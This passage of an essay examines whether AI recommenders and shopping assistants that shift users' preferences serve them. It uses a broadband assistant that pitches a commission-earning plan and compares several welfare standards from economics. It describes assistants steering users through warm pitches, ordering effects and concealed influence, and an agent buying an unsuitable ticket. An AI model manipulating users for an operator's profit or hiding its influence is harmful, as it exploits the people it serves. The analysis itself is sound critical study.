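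Repeated exposure to the warm AI seems to have changed what people wanted. An analyst who saw only the rising demand would conclude that the AI was serving its users increasingly well, even though its appeal was fading and it had no measurable benefit for their emotional or social health. However, this demand is a stated intention, and for most people liking and wanting moved in the same direction. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less.

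Exposure can also affect how people use AI advice in general. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Those with personalised models came to differ from the rest in their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. An assistant that makes users more willing to consult it also gets more opportunities to influence them.

### Recording preferences and keeping an unexposed group

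The simplest safeguard is to record what users prefer before the assistant recommends anything. With the broadband user's January rankings on record, the operator couldn't present C's dominance in July as a preference the user already had. But the user's preferences may have changed for reasons other than the recommendations, such as a baby born in March who keeps the household at home every evening.

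A comparison group can separate such causes from the pitches. Suppose users are randomly assigned to hear the pitches or not. In January, 10% of each group rank C first on the price-first page. In July, 40% of the users who heard the pitches rank it first, compared with 18% of those who didn't. The unexposed group's 8-point rise has other causes, so the pitches account for the remaining 22 points. The analyst should repeat the comparison on the speed-first page and wait some weeks after the last pitch, so that any temporary effect can fade. Even then, the result is an average, so it can't show which of the 40% would have ranked C first without the pitches.

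Unexposed people are hard to find on an established platform. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were already using the algorithm at the start. A study of only those people would have found no political effect. Platforms' own experiments often compare one recommender with another. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), the control group at Netflix kept the existing recommendation system. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 5% of customers saw recommendations based on popularity. Such comparisons can show the effect of better or more personal recommendations, but they miss any change that both systems cause.

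An operator that can't withhold the recommender could try to predict what would have happened without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes training a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would change under different recommenders, then penalising shifts away from their natural course. It tests this method on simulated users. Ashton and Franklin object that the method defines "natural" as whatever happens when users see random recommendations, and that it penalises changes that users would welcome.

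### Asking users which changes they would welcome

Ashton and Franklin think that only a person's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually led him to like them would change his preferences in a way he wants, while one that kept him away from mushrooms would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose.

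People also care about how they change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, in which someone else deliberately changes a person's preferences without permission. They suggest that a recommender could first describe the likely effect of its recommendations and ask for consent, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The broadband assistant might ask in January whether the user wants to become keener on television, and whether six months of pitches would be an acceptable way to bring that about. A user could reasonably say yes to the first question and no to the second, and ask for a free trial instead.

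The assistant would have to predict its own influence quite well to ask an honest question. It would also write the question, so the user's answer would be another choice made in a frame the assistant had set. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their full consent. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

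The date of the question therefore matters. A user who has come to love television by July may well be glad of it, just as Bob the believer is glad to see conspiracy content. Their January answer came before the six months of persuasion, but they gave it without knowing what the package would be like to live with.

### Why the earlier preferences have no automatic authority

A student who finds poetry dull in September may love it by June because of a good teacher. If we always judged the student's welfare by the September preferences, we could never count that change as an improvement. Experience also changes people's preferences, and they often regard the later ones as better informed.

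Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a second example. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. The actions, rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's. Many people would allow the trainer and forbid the conspiracy feed, but a rule based only on this mathematical structure must treat them the same way. ParetoUD forbids both. The reasons for treating them differently are outside the model. For instance, the conspiracy theories are presumably false, and Diana may have signed up for a trainer. Even her case is debatable, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

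So neither column of the broadband table is automatically the better guide to the user's welfare. If the user has been living with plan C, that is a reason to trust the July ranking, because in January they could only guess how much they would watch. But the company behind the pitches earns a commission on C, which is a reason to doubt that ranking.

An experiment could help separate these influences by randomly assigning new users to get the pitches, a free trial of C, both or neither. After a few weeks without pitches, everyone would choose among the plans at full price on the price-first and speed-first pages. If people who had only the trial chose C as often as those who had both, experience alone would be enough to produce the new preference, and the operator would have a much better case. If the trial made no difference and only the pitches raised demand for C, the preference would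 not come from experience with the product. That would be a good reason to distrust it, though not a conclusive one, since a friend's persuasion can also lead people to things they enjoy for a long time.

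## Other standards for saying that a recommendation serves a user

Whether plan C is good for a user who has learned to like it depends on what makes anything good for a person, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. The debate over framing has produced at least seven standards. Three cases from the broadband example bring out how they differ:

- The user buys C after the paid pitch.
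- The user picks A when price comes first and B when speed comes first.
- After six months of pitches, the user ranks C first in every frame.

In each case, all three plans stay on sale at the same prices.

### Deferring to informed choices

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, lists three premises of standard welfare economics: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern those judgments, and people choose in order to benefit themselves. He drops the second premise but still treats people as the best judges, except where they misunderstand what they are choosing. By his standard, a recommendation serves the user if it matches the choices the user makes when they correctly understand the plans.

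He gives two reasons for deferring to the user. The user's view of their life should come first because it is their life. Experience is also private, so the user knows what an evening of television is like for them, while an analyst can only guess.

When informed choices conflict, Bernheim accepts a partial answer. If someone values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, he concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. Such a range can still identify some good and bad purchases. If the user values C's television package at between £5 and £15 a month, it is a good buy at £4 and a bad one at £20, but we can't tell from the range whether it is a good buy at £10.

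But if people have no stable preferences, it is unclear why their choices should count for more than what they say about their lives. Bernheim thinks that a person can be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how they are doing. They form an overall judgment only when they have to choose something or answer a question, so choices and survey answers both express such judgments. He replies that the two judgments have different purposes. Users who choose for themselves are trying to select something for their own benefit, as an adviser must do for them, whereas survey respondents are trying to choose words.

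Another objection concerns what counts as understanding. Bernheim uses a compound-interest test to decide whether to trust people's valuations of an investment described by its interest rate. The economist Sugden objects that investment firms describe returns both as a rate and as a final sum, and that neither description is more correct. In his view, someone who can't convert one into the other lacks a mathematical skill, which doesn't show that they made a mistake. Bernheim answered in 2021 that the method assumes only that people care about the size of the payoffs. This is reasonable, since few people want a rate of return for its own sake. The problem is harder when the facts are partly clear. A user may know that C costs £45 a month for 24 months without realising that this comes to £1,080, and the analyst has to decide whether this user understands the price.

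### What the user would choose without errors

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what a person would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Critics call this "preference purification", because the analyst removes errors from people's choices and treats what remains as their true preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also defends purification, although he regards preferences as evidence of well-being rather than what it consists in.

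Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes one way to do this for choices under risk. The analyst fits a model of how people actually choose, including their exaggerated fear of losses and distorted sense of probabilities, then corrects for both and uses the resulting preferences to measure welfare.

Purification is attractive because it is meant to give an answer where Bernheim's standard gives none. An adviser has to recommend A or B, and if the user has a true ranking that framing effects obscure, one of the two plans is right.

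Sugden, building on work with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, doubts that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. He argues that purification treats each person as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce a single consistent ranking. Sugden imagines SuperReasoner, a version of an ordinary person with perfect information, reasoning and willpower. Suppose SuperReasoner shops for broadband. He knows every price and speed, but nothing he knows determines exactly how much speed is worth to him. He may still lean towards plan A when price comes first and towards plan B when speed does, without making any error, in which case purification would not resolve the conflict.

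A defender could say that a rational person would settle on one exchange rate between price and speed and stick to it, to avoid being talked into a series of losing trades. Thoma replies that this wouldn't help the analyst. If SuperReasoner's exchange rate is arbitrary, nobody can work out what it is. Even if somebody could, the rate would be more precise than the real user's preferences.

Sunstein's answer, as Sugden paraphrases it, is that the important cases are so clear that nobody needs a definition of error. That is convincing when a user gets the price of C wrong, but it doesn't help with A and B, where there is no obvious error. Sugden adds that if the standard is people's own judgment, they have to agree that they made an error. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator who made companies display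 the important clauses. Sunstein also supports fuel-economy rules for cars, arguing that buyers neglect fuel costs even when they see them on a label. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves believe this. Many users who bought C after the pitch would probably deny that it had influenced them, since few people in the book-shopping experiment noticed any bias.

### What the user wants for its own sake

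Thoma agrees that Sugden's objection defeats purification but thinks Bernheim's approach survives. She starts from what she calls the anti-paternalist ideal, that economists should measure a person's welfare by that person's own view of what is good for them.

Both ways of understanding true preferences under this ideal have problems. If they are real mental states, then everyone who responds to a frame is acting against their own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only what the person would want in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Thoma gives the example of someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if they already knew everything in print, which doesn't make learning worthless to them today.

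She solves this by basing welfare on "direct desires", which are desires for things a person wants for their own sake. The broadband user might want relaxing evenings and freedom from money worries. A preference for one plan over another is a conclusion about which plan serves those desires better, and it can be wrong. A recommendation serves the user if it satisfies their direct desires better overall.

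This gives a reason to use P* that doesn't depend on a hidden ranking. Suppose the user understands the plans. If they always pick A over C, their desires favour A however they weigh them. If they switch between A and B, their desires are too imprecise to rank the two, and neither choice is a mistake.

Sugden replies that desires can depend on the moment as much as choices do. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that things seem more important while we are thinking about them. A user who has just heard about film nights may really care more about relaxing evenings for the next ten minutes. Thoma can treat such a brief change as more imprecision in the user's desires. Six months of pitches are a bigger problem for her account, because they may leave the user with a precise and lasting desire for television. Her account doesn't settle whether the January or the July desires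 count.

### Judging the options instead of the choice

Sugden's own proposal, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, even if their choices are inconsistent. On this view, a recommender serves users by widening the set of things they can choose from and harms them by narrowing it, so there is no need to rank the plans.

Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can know that a larger pension is better without knowing whether at 75 you will want a world cruise, help with the cost of care, or a bequest to a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser who recommends the larger pension doesn't need a view about what matters in your life. He wants economists to advise citizens in the same way, treating them as people looking for rules they could all agree to.

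The opportunity criterion gives grounds to object to a buying agent that can buy only B or C, because the user can no longer get A through it. It gives no grounds to object to the pitch, since the user could have bought A or B on the same terms. It probably also gives none to object to an assistant that never mentions A, as long as A remains on sale, which is a serious gap in a standard meant to protect users from recommenders.

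Brennan and Kliemt (2021), in *Sugden's Community of Advantage*, object that the approach needs moral assumptions that Sugden doesn't state. They argue that he is either judging society from an impartial viewpoint after all or relying on a norm that people must respect one another's choices. Sugden answers that he is advising people about what each of them has reason to want, as the pension adviser does, and isn't making a claim about ultimate moral value.

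Sugden reports that Bernheim, in his 2021 reply, suspected the opportunity approach would be as indecisive as P*, which often ranks few options unless the analyst excludes some choices. Sugden responds that P* is indecisive because people's choices conflict, whereas his own criterion doesn't use their actual choices. He accepts Bernheim's point that the criterion for whole markets is pass-or-fail, so it can't rank two markets that both fail it. He sketches an extension in which opportunity grows when people can make more exchanges with one another.

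The criterion for individuals has a similar limit, because it compares two menus only if one contains everything in the other. It can't show whether an assistant that sells A and B is better than one that sells B and C.

The approach is least useful when preferences change. Sugden considers a small town where a hypermarket opens. Some residents wish they could stay away because they fear what it will do to their preferences, but they can't resist the range and the prices. The hypermarket may also change its customers' tastes, which then spread to their neighbours. Sugden concedes that he says little in his book about the residents who can't resist and doesn't consider the spread of tastes at all. An assistant that pitches C every week raises the same worry about temptation, and the user doesn't have to go anywhere to be tempted.

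### Knowing what influenced the choice

In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) share Sugden's reluctance to judge what people choose, but they think some people would object to their own choices if they knew what had caused them. In their example, a restaurant puts the cake at the front of the buffet because customers tend to take whatever is in front, and a customer takes it without realising that its position influenced the choice.

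Their criterion uses two sets. M contains everything that influences the person's choice, and K contains everything the person is aware of. M∖K is therefore the set of influences that the person doesn't know about. A situation with sets M and K is better than one with M′ and K′ if

M∖K ⊂ M′∖K′,

which means that the unknown influences in the better situation are only some of those in the worse one. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call this the self-determination criterion.

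Suppose price, speed, the order of the page and the warmth of the pitch all influence the broadband user, who is aware only of price and speed. If the assistant explains that people tend to favour whichever feature comes first, the user is unaware only of the warmth's influence. The user's situation has improved, even if they still buy the same plan.

This criterion is appealing because it leaves the decision to the user without taking the current frame for granted. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between a health programme with a certain result and a gamble. 72% chose the certain programme when the description counted the lives saved, but only 22% did when it counted the deaths, although the numbers were equivalent. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would show people both descriptions and accept whatever they then decided. They would even rather someone smoked, fully understanding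 why, than lived healthily because of pressures the person hadn't noticed.

Like Sugden's criterion for individuals, this one compares two sets only when one contains the other, so it can't rank a campaign that tells people about the addictive power of sugar against one that tells them about the effects of marketing. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest giving priority to the influences with the largest effect on behaviour. For a shopping assistant, that would probably mean explaining the pitch before explaining the order of the list, since the pitch had a much larger effect in the book-shopping experiment.

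Awareness may not protect users, though. In that experiment, warnings and "Sponsored" labels did little to weaken the pitch. An operator could also add a new form of persuasion and meet the criterion by describing it, because M∖K excludes known influences. Telling users about the commission isn't enough, because the commission influences the assistant. Users need to know that a pitch like this one changes what people buy.

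### Measuring how users feel

An analyst could measure whether users' lives go better instead of studying their choices. By this standard, recommending C serves users if they report more happiness or satisfaction with C than they would have reported with another plan.

Such a measure can show when people choose something that doesn't benefit them, which their choices alone would not show. In the month-long study of AI companions, people's demand for the AI grew, but they got no measurable benefit from it.

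Researchers, however, observe only the happiness that people report. Bernheim imagines someone who threatens to shoot you unless you say you are extremely happy. You comply, and your reported happiness rises as your real happiness falls. Milder pressure has the same effect. If a policy cuts incomes by 5% and also makes complaining unfashionable, reports may improve while people become worse off.

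Even honest reports need a scale, and people may choose their own. Suppose they use the midpoint of the scale, m, for the level of well-being they are used to. If u is a person's actual well-being and ū is the level they expect, the reported level is

h = m + u − ū.

If users rate a plan against their expectations, a survey can miss differences in well-being. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, a user whose well-being on plan A is 6, and who has come to expect 6, reports 4. A user whose well-being on plan C is 3, and who expects 3, also reports 4. In the hotel and coffee experiment, people reported nearly equal satisfaction however strongly the explanations steered them. That could mean that the steering harmed nobody, or that people compared their choice with what they had expected of it. Bernheim uses the same comparison with expectations to explain how richer societies could become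 happier without reporting it.

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In another of Bernheim's examples, a woman at a party says she would be happier with wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. "Happier" covers only part of what she cares about. A question about satisfaction may cover everything she cares about but give some things too much weight. If her parents used to tell her that she must feel satisfied whenever she finished something difficult, the word "satisfied" may make her think mainly of achievement. A user who rates their happiness with C may similarly think of the films and forget the bill.

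Timing is another difficulty. Bernheim asks whether we should judge a 25-year-old's life from their perspective at 25 or at 50. The same question arises over a shorter period with the broadband user's reports in January and July.

Supporters of these measures reply that people usually know how they feel and are willing to say so, and that choices are inconsistent too. Bernheim accepts that reports are useful evidence, but he would use them to predict what people would choose if they understood their options. A practical compromise for the broadband operator would be to assign plans at random and ask users specific questions, such as how often they watched television or worried about the bill. The answers depend less on each person's own scale than ratings of happiness do, although someone still has to decide how much each answer matters.

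### Following what users say they want

A recommendation could be said to serve a user if it fits what the user asked for. Users can give instructions before any seller has spoken to them, and can rule out things that their past choices would never show they wanted to avoid.

They can also leave things out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out.

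To find out whether choices communicate preferences better than instructions, Ellis and Huang ran an online experiment with 267 Americans. Each person chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, with their earlier choices still in view. Afterwards they made 13 similar choices themselves. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the experiment began, predicted these later choices from different information:

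| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| An AI-written description of the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The agent needed only two well-selected earlier choices to do as well as it did with the instructions. The AI-written descriptions did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey these preferences, but people had trouble finding the right words. People whose choices were least consistent with the standard theory of choice under risk had the most trouble. For each such inconsistency, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 points with choice data.

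People also couldn't tell which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The experiment measures prediction, not welfare. An agent scored a point when it matched what the person later chose, even if that choice was a mistake. No seller had influenced the earlier choices, whereas the broadband user bought under a pitch. An agent that learned from that purchase would learn to buy C, but an instruction from January to keep the bill down would lead it to A.

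Agents may then have to choose between a user's instructions and the user's record. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Whether the user gets A or C could therefore depend on which company's model the assistant uses.

### How the standards judge the three cases

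The last column of the table lists what an analyst needs to know besides the user's choices.

| Standard | User buys C after the pitch | A or B, depending on the frame | User comes to prefer C | What choices alone don't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Wrong if the pitch misled the user; otherwise no ranking | Either plan is acceptable | C is best if the user understands the plans and only July counts | Whether the user understood the plans |
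| Error-free preferences | Wrong if the user would reject C without errors | One plan is right | Depends on whether errors caused the change | What counts as an error, and what the user would choose without it |
| Direct desires | Wrong if the user misjudged what C would do for them | Either plan is acceptable | C is best by the July desires | What the user wants for its own sake |
| Opportunity | No objection | No objection | No objection | Which plans the user could really have bought, and on what terms |
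| Self-determination | Worse than the same pitch with its influence explained | Better if the user knows that the order matters | Better if the user knows what the pitches have done | What influences the user, and which influences they know about |
| Measured well-being | Wrong if another plan would leave the user better off | The plan that leaves the user better off | C is best only if life with it goes better | A reliable measure of well-being |
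| Stated wants | Wrong if C goes against the instructions | The plan that fits the instructions | Depends on when the user gave the instructions | The instructions, and what they leave out |

A pitch that gives the wrong price for C fails several standards. Bernheim objects because the user misunderstood the plan, Thoma because C doesn't serve the desires the user bought it for, and Thaler and Sunstein because the user lacked information. If the pitch is truthful, Thaler and Sunstein can still argue that a warm description of film nights distracted the user from the bill, which they would call an error of attention, but Bernheim and Thoma need evidence that the user came away with a false belief about C.

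Four of the standards don't rank A against B, but their reasons lead them to different judgments of the same assistant. Suppose the operator earns a little more from B than from A, so the assistant always mentions speed first. Bernheim and Thoma would not object to the result, because they regard both plans as acceptable. Sugden would not object either, because A is still for sale. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would object if the user doesn't know that the order affects the choice, even though they have no opinion about which plan is better.

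Bernheim and Sugden would both likely say that the recommendation served the user who has come to love C, Bernheim because the user now understands C and consistently chooses it, and Sugden because the user was always free to buy something else. Measured well-being is the standard most likely to conflict with the judgment of a satisfied and well-informed user, because it might show that people with C sleep less or worry more about money.

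### Faulting the recommender without overruling the user

The opportunity and self-determination criteria never require an analyst to overrule users by deciding that they should have had a different plan from the one they accepted. An analyst can use these criteria to object that an agent removed A from the menu, or that an assistant concealed what its pitch does to people, without judging which plan is best. As a result, both criteria permit a truthful, fully explained and relentless campaign for a bad plan.

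Bernheim's and Thoma's standards allow a purchase to be overruled only when it fails to achieve what the user was trying to achieve. Thoma worries that even this may be too paternalistic. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get it. This worry is serious when a government wants to ban plan C. It is much weaker against a rule that the assistant must state C's full cost before the user pays, because that rule restricts the assistant and the user can still buy C.

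An analyst can also object to a recommendation on the user's behalf by citing the user's instructions. A user who asked for the cheapest adequate plan and got a pitch for C can fairly complain about the assistant. But if the user then accepted C, an analyst who sides with the instructions overrules that choice, unless the user said beforehand that the instructions should prevail.

Purification and measured well-being can depart furthest from the user's own judgment, since both allow an analyst to tell someone who is informed and content that they have the wrong plan. They also require the information that is hardest to get, namely how a person would choose without any errors or how well their life is really going. A regulator can more easily check the menu using the operator's systems and test users' understanding with a few questions at checkout.

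Finding out what influences users takes experiments with different frames. An operator that has tried many pitches to see which sells C best has already run such experiments. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think economists who discover what drives people's behaviour should tell those people, instead of passing the knowledge to somebody who wants to steer them. If the same duty applies to operators, the broadband assistant's operator should show its users the results of its sales tests.
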